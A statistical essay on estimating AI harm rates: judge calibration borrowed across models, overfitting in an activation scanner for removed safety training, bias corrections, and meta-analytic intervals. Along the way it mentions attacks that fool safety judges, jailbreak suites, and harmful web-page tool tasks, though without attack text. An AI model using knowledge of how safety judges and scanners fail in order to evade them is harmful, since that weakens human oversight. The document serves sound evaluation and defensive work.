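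The formula also works for accuracy, with "correct" in place of "harmful". In mathematics, Mistral Large's acceptance rate for correct answers was six points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and its rejection rate for wrong answers was also six points lower. Fiedler calculates a bias of −5.4 points, which accounts for most of the 7.3-point error in Gemma 3's accuracy. In biology, both judges accepted only 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 98.8% (Mistral Large) and 97.5% (Gemma 4) of Qwen's. With Mistral Large, the formula gives a bias of about −46 points.

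| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.397 (0.297 to 0.494) | 0.516 (0.418 to 0.612) | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.642 (0.551 to 0.728) | 0.671 (0.582 to 0.759) | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 (−0.056 to 0.247) | 0.382 (0.276 to 0.494) | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.181 (0.027 to 0.340) | 0.528 (0.415 to 0.639) | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

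Collot and colleagues warn that judges may favour models from their own family. Favouritism can't explain these results, because Gemma 4 was harsher on Gemma 3, a model from its own family, and so was Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either.

### Coverage when the judge treats two models differently

In Fiedler's simulations, model B was five points more accurate than model A, and the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity for each model. He first varied J while keeping the difference in J between the models at 0.05. The borrowed correction had less than 95% coverage even at moderate values of J, and its coverage dropped further as J fell. PPI++ with separate labels had close to 95% coverage throughout. He then fixed J at 0.3 for model A and raised it for model B. When the difference reached 0.3, the borrowed correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw judge labels.

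Rare harms are a harder case than this simulation. When sensitivity and specificity change by the same amount, the two terms in the bias formula partly cancel, and they cancel completely at a harm rate of 50%. At a harm rate near 1%, they barely cancel because the specificity term has nearly all the weight.

Suppose two models both have a harm rate of 1.2%. On the old model, the judge has the sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.98 from the earlier examples, but on the new one its specificity is 0.97. The evaluator has 10,000 outputs from each model and uses the old calibration set of 100 harmful and 400 harmless outputs for both. On average, the new model would appear 1.2 percentage points more harmful, and the confidence interval for the difference would have a half-width of only 0.6 points. The interval would contain the true difference of zero about 4% of the time.

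The interval is so narrow because both corrected rates use the same estimated specificity, which cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. For a single model, uncertainty about the specificity made up 94% of the variance. Sharing the calibration set removes this uncertainty from the comparison, but it assumes that the specificity is the same for both models. With more outputs, the interval would be narrower, but it would still be centered on the wrong value.

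### Which changes each method survives

A new model can differ from the old one in how often it does harm, in how easily the judge detects that harm, or in both. A simulation by Lee and colleagues showed that Rogan-Gladen remains valid when only the harm rate changes, but PPI does not, because it needs the same mix of outputs in the calibration and test sets.

Suppose the old model's harm rate is 5%, the new model's is 1.2%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.85 and 0.98 for both. The judge flags 6.15% of the old model's outputs and 3.0% of the new one's. With large samples, Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 1.2%. PPI subtracts the old average error of 1.15 points and gives 1.8%. In general, its bias under such a change is

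bias of PPI = (1 − J)(h_old − h_new)

This bias reached ten points in either direction in the simulation by Lee and colleagues, where J was 0.6 and the two harm rates were up to 25 points apart. PPI++ does worse in the example, estimating 2.8%, because it gives less weight to the judge and more to the old model's human labels. A weight of 1/J would remove the bias, but Fiedler shows that PPI then becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

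Now suppose the new model still has a harm rate of 1.2%, but its harmless answers are easier to recognise, so the judge's specificity rises from 0.98 to 0.99. The flag rate falls to 2.0%, which is what the old specificity would produce on a model that does almost no harm. The borrowed Rogan-Gladen estimate still uses the old specificity, so it is 0.01% instead of 1.2%.

| Method and source of labels | Only the harm rate changes | The judge's error rates change |
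|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, old model's labels | Valid | Biased |
| PPI or PPI++, old model's labels | Biased | Biased |
| PPI or PPI++, random labels from the new model | Valid | Valid |

There is good evidence that the error rates of safety judges change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on other models and defences, and that many were close to random guessing (a J near zero). In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues changed only the style of the outputs in a data set, and the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. When they attacked the judges directly, some classified every harmful output as safe. At a harm rate of 1.2%, a 24-point fall in sensitivity, from 0.85 to 0.61, would lower the borrowed estimate to about 0.9%.

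### What a check costs

Fiedler proposes that evaluators report J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. A low J is a warning about any corrected estimate. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the models should not share calibration labels. Fiedler calls an interval that includes zero "necessary, but not sufficient" for sharing them.

An interval for the difference in J can include zero just because it is wide. In mathematics, the intervals for both judges included zero, yet both comparisons with borrowed labels gave wrong results with high confidence. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the estimated difference in J was only 0.03, but the formula gives a bias of about five points. With 430 labels per model, the uncertainty in the difference for Mistral Large was ±0.13, and narrowing it to ±0.03 would take more than 8,000 labels per model.

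Differences in a judge's error rates between two models can also partly cancel in J while adding up in the bias. On engineering questions, Mistral Large accepted 5.5 points more of Gemma 3's correct answers than of Qwen's, but rejected 15.9 points fewer of Gemma 3's wrong ones. The interval for the difference in J ran from −0.245 to 0.038, which includes zero. The differences add up in the bias because accepting more correct answers and accepting more wrong answers both raise the apparent accuracy. The comparison using borrowed labels favoured Gemma 3 by 20.8 points (12.2 to 31.9), when the true difference was 1.2 points. Checking the two error rates separately would have exposed the problem, because the interval for the change in rejected wrong answers excluded zero.

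The difference in J is an especially poor guide when harms are rare. In the example with a harm rate of 1.2%, a one-point change in specificity changes J by only 0.01 but the estimate by 1.2 points. A 20-point fall in sensitivity changes J by 0.20 but the estimate by only 0.3 points. Evaluators should therefore check specificity first.

The same caution applies to Collot and colleagues' recommendation to choose a judge by its J. In one of their examples, they prefer a judge with a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85 to one with 0.57 and 0.92. At harm rates near 1%, detecting a given difference between models would take about 9% fewer outputs with the second judge, because it makes fewer false flags, which add noise to the flag rate.

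All of these checks require human labels of the new model's outputs, which borrowing was supposed to avoid. Fiedler acknowledges this and suggests that evaluators can share calibration once they have established that a judge is stable for a particular set of models, but that set does not include a newly trained model.

The labeling burden is greatest for rare harms. To measure a change in specificity to within one percentage point when the specificity is about 0.98, people would have to label about 1,500 harmless outputs from each model. If they instead labeled a random sample of 1,500 outputs from the new model, they could estimate a harm rate of 1.2% without a judge, with a half-width of about 0.55 points.

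*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a more direct check. People label a small sample of each new model's outputs, and the evaluator tests whether the calibrated judge scores are right on average. Three variants of a chatbot passed, while one instructed to be unhelpful failed, with an average error of −0.31. A small sample is enough to detect an error that large, but it could easily miss an error of one percentage point.

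*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studied the related problem of carrying the calibration of a judge's probability scores from one task to another. With 1,024 labels, its test for failed calibration detected only 13% of failures, so passing the test does not show that a calibration still holds. Recalibrating with 16 labels from the new task worked better than borrowing the old calibration. Sixteen labels are far too few to estimate a harm rate of 1%, but here too, the new model's labels are more useful in the estimate than in a test of the old calibration. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tests for the same kind of average error that PPI subtracts, so an evaluator who has measured this error can correct for it whether or not the test detects a difference.

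## A safety score fitted to the data it is computed from

Borrowed calibration goes wrong because the judge's error rates come from different outputs. Fitting a score's parameters to the same data used to compute it causes another error, which usually makes the score too high. For example, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes AMS, a scanner released by Google that checks the internals of an openly available language model for signs that somebody has removed its safety training. The scanner gives Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, a score of 8.37, which is above the paper's own 95% bootstrap interval for that score, 3.64 to 7.95.

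### Sixteen pairs and one direction

The scanner doesn't read the model's answers. It feeds the model 16 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a similarly worded harmless one, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. At the end of each prompt it records the activations, the thousands of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. The average for the harmful prompts minus the average for the harmless ones gives a direction. The scanner then projects every prompt onto this direction, which reduces it to a single number, and computes

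separation = (mean of harmful prompts − mean of harmless prompts) / pooled standard deviation

It does this for layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the layer with the largest separation. A score above 3.5 is a pass, 2.0 to 3.5 is a warning, and below 2.0 is critical. PyPI's *AMS*, the tool's documentation, shows how to run the scan as an automatic check before deployment.

Messenger writes the scores with a σ, which is the spread between prompts, not a standard error. The score therefore measures how far apart the groups are, not how certain anyone can be about that distance. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) nevertheless describes separations of 4 to 8σ as "high statistical confidence".

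Messenger scanned 14 models for three concepts (harmful content, prompt injection and refusal), which makes 42 combinations of model and concept. The median width of the 95% intervals was 3.36. Of the 42 intervals, 26 contain the pass threshold of 3.5 and 14 contain the critical threshold of 2.0. These are some of the results for harmful content:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.37 | 3.64 to 7.95 |
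| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | 4.03 to 10.30 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 4.66 | 2.91 to 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusals removed | 3.33 | 1.82 to 5.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no safety training | 0.69 | 0.76 to 2.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no safety training | 0.48 | 0.52 to 1.63 |

### Why fitting inflates the score

A much smaller detector shows the problem. Suppose a model has a single activation, and in four pairs of prompts the harmful prompt's activation exceeds the harmless one's by 5, 1, −1 and 3. The detector uses the average gap, 2, as its weight. Its score is the average of the gaps after each is multiplied by that weight, which is 2 × 2 = 4. With unlimited pairs, the score would be δ², where δ is the true average gap. Squaring is a curved function, so the plug-in bias formula applies, and the score is too high on average by the variance of the average gap. The sample variance of the four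 gaps is 6.67, so the estimated bias is 6.67/4, or 1.67.

The scanner's separation score is also biased upward. Along the fitted direction, the gap between the two group averages equals the length of the difference between them, and the square of that length is the sum of the squared gaps in each activation. Sampling error makes each squared gap larger on average, and these biases add up. If harmful and harmless prompts did not differ, and the model had 200 independent and equally variable activations, the separation from 16 pairs would be about √(2 × 200/16) = 5, enough to pass. On new prompts, the same direction would give a separation of about zero.

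Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, and judging by the untrained models' scores of 0.48 and 0.69, the inflation is sometimes small. We can't tell from the published scores how much of the 8.37 is inflation. Choosing the layer with the highest score inflates the result further. If two layers are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the higher score is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average.

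The thresholds are also fitted to the data. They classify 11 of the 14 models correctly, according to the labels in Messenger's table. When he classified each model using thresholds recomputed from the other models, 10 were correct, and the pass threshold varied between 2.97 and 4.55.

### An estimate outside its own interval

Messenger computes percentile intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the 16 pairs. The score of 8.37 lies above the upper limit, so at least 97.5% of the resampled scores were lower. He attributes this to the upward bias from fitting the direction and recommends reporting the lower limit instead of the score.

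The bias is real, but the interval isn't evidence for it. The bootstrap treats the 16 pairs as the whole population, so the resampled scores are estimates of 8.37, and they came out too low. Taken at face value, this means the score is biased downward. If fitting noise inflates the original score, fitting the noise in each resample should inflate the score again, putting most resampled scores above the original. The two untrained models follow this pattern, with scores below their intervals, and Messenger's explanation doesn't cover these two cases.

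Repeated pairs could explain both patterns. A resample contains only about ten different pairs on average, some of them several times. If the scanner refits the direction, the extra noise raises the separation. But a repeated prompt also pulls the direction toward itself, so it stands out from prompts drawn once. This widens the spread within its group and lowers the separation. In a simplified calculation for pure noise, the first effect is larger only when the original score is below about 3.

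Messenger says he resampled "cached activation projections", which could mean he kept the direction fixed. If so, the resampled scores should centre near the original, and neither kind of miss would be likely. Whatever the cause, the resamples don't behave like new sets of 16 pairs, and the bootstrap is valid only if they do.

The failure is also clear from the basic bootstrap interval, another standard method, which doesn't overlap the percentile interval here even though both come from the same resamples. *Comparison of the h-index for Different Fields of Research Using Bootstrap Methodology* (2017) compares the two methods. The basic interval subtracts each percentile limit from twice the score, so its lower limit is 2 × 8.37 − 7.95 = 8.79 and its upper limit is 2 × 8.37 − 3.64 = 13.10. Reporting the lower percentile limit in place of the score isn't safe either, because it would raise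 the result for Llama-3.1-8B without safety training from 0.69 to 0.76.

### Sample splitting and cross-fitting

The most direct remedy is to fit the parameters on some of the data and compute the score on the rest. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, use this as one of two parts of a general method for averages that depend on fitted parameters. For the scanner, an evaluator would choose the layer and direction using eight pairs picked at random, then compute the separation on the other eight. Noise in the first eight pairs can't raise the score on the other eight, so the overfitting bias disappears.

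With the four gaps, fitting on 5 and 1 gives a weight of 3. The other two gaps average 1, so the score is 3 × 1 = 3. Other ways of halving the data give scores of 4 and 0, so the score can depend heavily on the split when the sample is small. A single split also usually wastes data. If the final average uses only half of the observations, its standard error is about 41% larger than if it used all of them.

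Cross-fitting recovers most of this loss by giving every observation a turn in each role:

1. Divide the data at random into K equal parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, fit the parameters on all the other folds.
3. Compute the score on the fold that was left out.
4. Average the K scores, or pool the left-out data into a single calculation.

Chernozhukov and colleagues generally recommend pooling, which is more stable in small samples. They also found that four or five folds worked better than two. With four folds of one gap each, the weights are 1, 2.33, 3 and 1.67. Multiplying each weight by the gap left out of it gives 5, 2.33, −3 and 5, which average 2.33.

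The result still depends on the random division. One suggested remedy is to repeat the analysis with several divisions and report the median estimate. Its variance is calculated by adding each estimate's squared distance from that median to the estimate's own variance, then taking the median of these sums. This accounts for variation between the divisions but doesn't add new data.

Both methods fail if related observations are split between the fitting and evaluation data. A paraphrase of a fitting prompt doesn't count as a new prompt, so each prompt family has to stay within one fold. Fitting on fewer pairs also gives a worse direction, so the cross-fitted separation will tend to be somewhat lower than what the direction from all 16 pairs would achieve on new prompts. Messenger mentions cross-validated direction selection as a future improvement but keeps the original estimator so that results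 stay comparable.

### Jackknife and bootstrap corrections

An evaluator can instead keep the fitted score and subtract an estimate of its bias. The jackknife recomputes the score n times, leaving out one observation each time. If the bias is proportional to 1/n, leaving one out increases it slightly, and the increase reveals its size:

estimated bias = (n − 1) × (average leave-one-out score − original score)

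Leaving out each of the four gaps in turn gives squared averages of 1, 5.44, 9 and 2.78. Their mean is 4.56, which is 0.56 above the original score of 4. The estimated bias is therefore 3 × 0.56 ≈ 1.67, and the corrected score is 2.33.

Multiplying by n − 1 also magnifies noise, which matters when the score jumps. If leaving out one pair makes the scanner choose another layer, the correction multiplies the effect on the average by 15. The formula is also wrong when two layers are equally good, because the bias from choosing between them then shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. Leaving out several observations at a time does not automatically fix these problems. *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series* (2017) shows that results can differ drastically depending on how many are left out.

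The bootstrap correction subtracts the bootstrap estimate of the bias, described earlier:

corrected score = 2 × original score − average resampled score

For the four gaps, the average over all 256 possible resamples is 5.25, so the corrected score is 2.75. The correction removes three quarters of the bias, because the variance in the resampling population is (n − 1)/n times the usual sample variance. Repeating the correction can remove more, but *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series* finds that repeating it indefinitely can make both bias and variance diverge for a function of a simple proportion.

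| Method | Score from the four gaps | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit and score on all the data | 4 | +1.67 | 5.7 |
| One random split into halves | 0, 3 or 4 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Cross-fitting with four folds | 2.33 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Jackknife | 2.33 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Bootstrap correction | 2.75 | +0.42 | 5.8 |

The last two columns assume normally distributed gaps with a true mean of 2 and a variance of 6.67. The drawback of the single split is unusually small here because the score is a product that uses both halves.

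The bootstrap correction would move the score of 8.37 in the wrong direction. If the average resampled score is near the middle of the interval, about 5.8, the correction would raise the score to about 10.9.

### BCa intervals

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which Efron introduced in 1987, adjusts the percentiles at which the interval ends and leaves the estimate alone. As *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) explains, one first finds the share of resampled scores at or below the original and converts it to a normal z value, z₀. If half of them are below, z₀ is zero. A second constant, a, measures skewness from the leave-one-out scores θ₍₋ᵢ₎ and their mean θ̄. *Moderating the Mediation Bootstrap for Causal Inference* (2024) gives the usual formulas:

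a = Σ(θ̄ − θ₍₋ᵢ₎)³ / ( 6 × [Σ(θ̄ − θ₍₋ᵢ₎)²]^(3/2) )

lower percentile = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

Here Φ converts a z value into a probability, and the upper percentile uses +1.96 instead of −1.96. If z₀ and a are both zero, the result is the ordinary percentile interval.

For the four gaps, that interval runs from 0 to 16. Of the 256 resamples, 106 score below 4 and 44 score exactly 4. Counting half of the ties as below 4 makes z₀ zero. With a = −0.03, the percentiles become 1.9% and 96.8%, and the interval is still 0 to 16. The score is too high on average, but z₀ measures only a shift in the median, which is zero here. Counting all the ties as below 4 changes the interval to 0.25 to 20.25, so four pairs are clearly too few for this method.

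BCa does better in large samples. *Data-driven Uncertainty Quantification for Systematic Coarse-grained Models* (2020) notes that it improves coverage from first to second order, so the coverage error shrinks faster as the sample grows. However, its limits are noisier because they depend on two more estimated constants and often on rarer resamples. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) found that bootstrap intervals did worse than classical ones in small samples.

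BCa can't fix the interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At least 97.5% of the resampled scores are below 8.37, so z₀ is at least 1.96. At exactly 1.96, the term containing *a* is zero and the lower percentile becomes 97.5%. The BCa interval would therefore start at 7.95 or higher. If all 1,000 resampled scores were below 8.37, z₀ would be infinite and BCa would give no interval.

### Making small errors harmless

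Cross-fitting removes the bias that comes from fitting parameters and computing the score on the same data, but the fitted parameters may still be wrong. Machine-learning methods often shrink their estimates to reduce variance, which biases them. Chernozhukov and colleagues combine cross-fitting with a formula whose average barely changes when the fitted parameters are slightly wrong. They call this property Neyman orthogonality, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

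In the small detector, suppose the true average gap δ is 2, so the target δ² is 4, but the fitted weight w is 2.2. On new pairs with gap d, the plain score wd averages 4.4, a 10% error. The score 2wd − w² averages 8.8 − 4.84 = 3.96, a 1% error. In general, this second score averages δ² − (w − δ)², so it falls short of the target by the square of the error in w. The derivative of this average with respect to w is zero at w = δ, which is the definition of orthogonality.

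An orthogonal score still needs splitting. If the weight comes from the same four gaps, the score is 2 × 2 × 2 − 2² = 4, as inflated as before. Without splitting, even an excellent fit can give an unreliable result. In an artificial example, Chernozhukov and colleagues add to each prediction a tiny share of that observation's own error. The predictions converge almost as fast as an ordinary average, but the bias grows relative to the standard error, and cross-fitting removes it.

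One way to build an orthogonal score is to add a correction for the fitted parameter to the plug-in formula. Here the plug-in formula is w² and the correction is 2w(d − w). The efficient estimate for judge labels, discussed earlier, has the same structure.

Their main example estimates the effect of a treatment. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a safety instruction changes the harm rate, using logs in which the instruction was more common for some types of request. Let Y be 1 for a harmful answer and D be 1 if the instruction was present. For a request of type X, g(X) is the harm rate without the instruction and m(X) is the probability that it was present. If the effect θ is the same for every type, the orthogonal estimate solves

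average of (D − m̂(X)) × (Y − Dθ − ĝ(X)) = 0

The plain version uses D in place of D − m̂(X). If m(X) is 50% throughout and ĝ is two percentage points too high everywhere, the plain estimate of θ is wrong by two points. With the same error in ĝ and m̂ wrong by five points everywhere, the orthogonal estimate is wrong by only about 0.4 points, because its bias depends on the product of the two errors.

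### When the normal interval is valid

With N independent observations, the interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × σ̂/√N, with σ̂² = (average of ψ²)/J²

where ψ is the orthogonal score at the estimate and J is its average slope in θ. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the coverage approaches 95% as N grows, under these conditions:

- The score averages zero at the true θ and is orthogonal there, at least approximately.
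- The fitted parameters come from other folds and are accurate enough. In general, their error must shrink faster than N^(−1/4). In the treatment example, the product of the two errors must shrink faster than 1/√N, so one good fit can make up for a poor one.
- J isn't close to zero. Otherwise the data hardly determine θ.
- The score has a variance above zero and no extreme tails.

The N^(−1/4) arises because the fitted parameter's error affects the estimate through its square. With 10,000 observations, N^(−1/4) is 0.1, and its square is 0.01, the same as 1/√N. An error that large would shift the estimate by about as much as the estimate's standard error, and the interval would miss the true value too often.

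Cross-fitting would remove most of the inflation from AMS scores, but 16 pairs are too few to rely on this theorem. The scanner fits thousands of coordinates to those pairs, and changing a single pair can change which layer it chooses. Messenger also wrote the pairs himself instead of drawing them from a population of prompts. A more trustworthy interval would need many more pairs from independent sources and a layer fixed in advance.

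## One average over several test suites and models

Researchers often average harm rates across several models or test suites and publish a single figure. The width of its confidence interval depends on whether the average is meant to describe only those models or suites, or a larger group they represent. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports a mean harm rate of 74.5% over seven small open models. The 95% interval is about ± 2 points if the average describes only those seven models, and about ± 15 points if it describes a larger group of models.

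Each model had a tool that fetches web pages and was asked to open a given page and use it for one of 296 harmful tasks from HarmBench. If the model called the tool, it received a stored copy of the page and wrote an answer. GPT-4o graded the answer from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. The 74.5% is the average share of harmful answers after a tool call, and the models differed greatly in how often they called the tool.

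| Model | Calls | Harm rate after a call | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 190 | 51.1% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 208 | 60.1% | 3.4 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 131 | 68.7% | 4.1 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 250 | 76.8% | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 206 | 78.2% | 2.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 266 | 86.8% | 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 100% | 0 |

### These seven models or models in general

Suppose first that the target is the average of these seven models on tasks like the 296. Let ĥ_g be the estimated harm rate of group g (a model or a suite), v_g the variance of that estimate, and w_g a weight chosen in advance, with the weights adding up to one. Then

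average = Σ w_g ĥ_g, variance of the average = Σ w_g² v_g

With weights of 1/7, the standard error is 1.1 points and the half-width is 2.2 points, so the interval runs from 72.3% to 76.7%. Differences between the models don't enter the formula, because every repetition would use the same seven models.

The formula also assumes that the seven estimates are independent. But all the models received the same tasks, and a task that gets a harmful answer from one model is more likely to get one from another. If every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be about 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2 times as large, and the half-width would grow to about 3.2 points.

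Now suppose that the seven models are a sample of models in general. A different seven would have different harm rates, so the spread between models becomes the main source of error. The seven rates have a standard deviation of 16.4 points, which gives a standard error of 16.4/√7 = 6.2. Seven values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier is 2.45, from Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. The half-width is 15.1 points and the interval runs from 59.4% to 89.7%, and adding more tasks would hardly narrow it.

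This second interval is valid only if the seven models resemble a random sample of the models it is supposed to cover. The seven have between 3 and 12 billion parameters, and five of them belong to the Llama and Mistral families. Nawal and colleagues also tested three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found harm rates of 43.8%, 77.9% and 36.5%. The average of these three rates, 52.7%, is below the interval's lower limit. Three models are too few to establish that closed models do better on this test, but the result is a good reason not to apply the 74.5% to them.

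The interval for the average is also much narrower than the prediction interval, the range in which a single new model is likely to fall. The prediction interval's half-width is the standard deviation times 2.45 × √(1 + 1/7), which here is 43 points. The interval runs from about 32% to the maximum of 100%, and it does contain all three closed models.

### Weights and the model with 23 cases

Pooling all the calls gives 919 harmful answers in 1,274, or 72.1%. This is a mean of the models' rates, weighted by each model's number of calls. Mistral 7B has a weight of 14.3% in the unweighted average but only 1.8% in the pooled rate. Removing it would lower the unweighted average by 4.2 points to 70.3%, a change almost twice the half-width of the narrower interval.

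Both choices are valid, but they measure different things. The unweighted mean is the expected harm rate for a random call from a randomly chosen model. The pooled rate is the share of harmful answers among all calls, so models that call the tool more often count for more. Nawal and colleagues use both. Their abstract gives the unweighted mean of 74.5% beside a pooled rate of 33.6% for harmful calls that the model accompanied with a written refusal. The unweighted mean for the latter would be 28.1%. The published interval for the pooled rate, 31.1% to 36.2%, is a Wilson interval that treats the 1,274 calls as independent, although up to seven of them come from the same task.

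The choice of weights would hardly matter if every model had the same number of cases. The numbers are nearly equal when one counts harmful answers to all the requests, whether or not the model called the tool. By that measure the average is 55.5%, and Mistral 7B's rate is 67.2%, because it also gave harmful answers to most of the requests where it didn't call the tool.

Mistral 7B causes a second problem. All 23 of its answers were harmful, so its estimated variance is zero and it adds nothing to the standard error of the average, even though its rate is among the least certain of the seven. Nawal and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 85.7% to 100% for it. If its true rate were 85.7%, the average would fall by two points. An evaluator can include this uncertainty by combining the distances from each estimate to its own Wilson limits, l_g and u_g:

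lower limit = average − √( Σ w_g² (ĥ_g − l_g)² )

upper limit = average + √( Σ w_g² (u_g − ĥ_g)² )

The resulting interval is 71.5% to 76.6%. It extends further below the average than above it, because Mistral 7B's true rate can only be lower than 100%.

### Random-effects intervals

Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine trials that measured different true effects. In a random-effects meta-analysis, the groups' true rates are draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ². (The hierarchical models described earlier make this assumption in logits.) The estimate of μ is a weighted mean with weights

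w_g = 1/(v_g + τ̂²)

A precise group counts for more, but if τ̂² is large the weights are nearly equal.

The most common estimate of τ² is DerSimonian and Laird's. It starts from the weights a_g = 1/v_g and the weighted mean ĥ_a that they produce, and measures how far the groups lie from it:

Q = Σ a_g (ĥ_g − ĥ_a)²

With G groups and no real differences between them, Q would be about G − 1. The excess gives the variance between groups, with negative values set to zero:

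τ̂² = (Q − (G − 1)) / (Σ a_g − Σ a_g²/Σ a_g)

The DerSimonian-Laird interval is then μ̂ ± 1.96/√(Σ w_g).

This calculation fails for Mistral 7B because its estimated variance is zero, which gives it infinite weight and makes the first weighted mean 100%. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* describes the more general problem that estimated variances in small studies are imprecise and may be correlated with the results. One solution is to add two imaginary answers, one harmful and one harmless, to Mistral 7B's 23, which lowers its rate to 96% and gives it a standard error of 3.9 points. Q is then 126, compared with about 6 expected from chance alone, and τ̂ is 13.7 points. The final weights are all between 13.9% and 14.8%.

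The Hartung-Knapp interval keeps the same weighted mean but takes its standard error from the observed spread of the groups, and uses the t distribution:

μ̂ ± t × √( Σ w_g (ĥ_g − μ̂)² / ((G − 1) Σ w_g) )

With equal weights, this is exactly the ± 15 calculation above.

| Calculation | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These seven models, equal weights | 74.5% | 72.3% to 76.7% |
| These seven models, from Wilson limits | 74.5% | 71.5% to 76.6% |
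| These seven models, calls pooled | 72.1% | 69.8% to 74.5% |
| Models in general, DerSimonian-Laird | 74.0% | 63.6% to 84.4% |
| Models in general, Hartung-Knapp | 74.0% | 59.8% to 88.2% |
| Models in general, equal weights and t | 74.5% | 59.4% to 89.7% |

The DerSimonian-Laird interval is too narrow when there are few groups. Partlett and Riley (2016) point out in *Random effects meta‐analysis* that the conventional formula treats the variance between studies as known. It is easy to calculate how much too narrow the interval is if the groups are equally large, their true rates are normally distributed, and the differences between those rates are much larger than the sampling error. The interval is then practically the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but the multiplier should come from the t distribution.

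| Number of groups | Correct multiplier | Coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 7 | 2.45 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 92% |

Under the same conditions, the Hartung-Knapp interval has 95% coverage at every number of groups. It is wider, though, and with only two suites it is usually too wide to use. In simulations with studies of different sizes, IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) found that Hartung-Knapp performed considerably better than DerSimonian-Laird (*The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*). *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a recent tutorial, recommends Hartung-Knapp as the primary method and warns against using DerSimonian-Laird with fewer than about ten studies.

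If a few groups happen to have very similar results, the Hartung-Knapp interval can be narrower than the sampling error within the groups would justify. In *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015) examine a more conservative version whose standard error cannot fall below the conventional one. This changes nothing in the seven-model example, because the Hartung-Knapp standard error is already 9% larger than the conventional one. In *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017) accept Hartung-Knapp as a suitable replacement for the conventional method but advise analysts to report conventional results beside it.

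Neither method was designed for harm rates close to zero. If nine suites have harm rates below 1% and the tenth has a rate of 20%, the rates don't follow a bell curve, and an interval for their mean can extend below zero.

### Resampling the prompts that groups share

If the models or suites are fixed, a cluster bootstrap can account for prompts that several of them share. The evaluator resamples prompts and keeps each prompt's results from every model or suite together, which preserves the correlations between groups without a separate term. In each resample, the evaluator recomputes the group rates and averages them with the original weights. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads, resamples 90 cases this way and takes the unweighted mean over five models in each of 10,000 resamples. It also reports the pooled counts, so readers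 can see both weightings.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, average over suites instead of models. They trained two small models to commit to a decision, such as refusing or complying, before each reply, and tested them on five suites of harmful conversations with several turns. For the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, the harm rates were:

| Suite | Conversations | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
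| AdvBench | 516 | 45.5% ± 4.3 |
| HarmBench | 785 | 37.5% ± 3.4 |
| MultiBreak | 500 | 40.2% ± 4.3 |
| CoSafe | 1,400 | 15.1% ± 1.8 |
| MHJ (attacks written by people) | 300 | 62.0% ± 5.4 |
| Unweighted average | | 40.1% ± 1.8 |

The suite intervals are Wilson intervals, and the last one comes from a bootstrap clustered by behaviour, the harmful act that the conversation aims at. The clustering made almost no difference. Combining the five half-widths as if all conversations were independent also gives √(4.3² + 3.4² + 4.3² + 1.8² + 5.4²)/5 = 1.8. This is a little surprising, since the AdvBench and HarmBench suites use the same behaviours in five kinds of attack. If differences between behaviours made up 30% of the variance in those two suites (ρ = 0.3), the half-width would be about 2.2. Either the kind of attack matters far more than the behaviour, or the bootstrap's clusters didn't group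 the five versions of each behaviour together.

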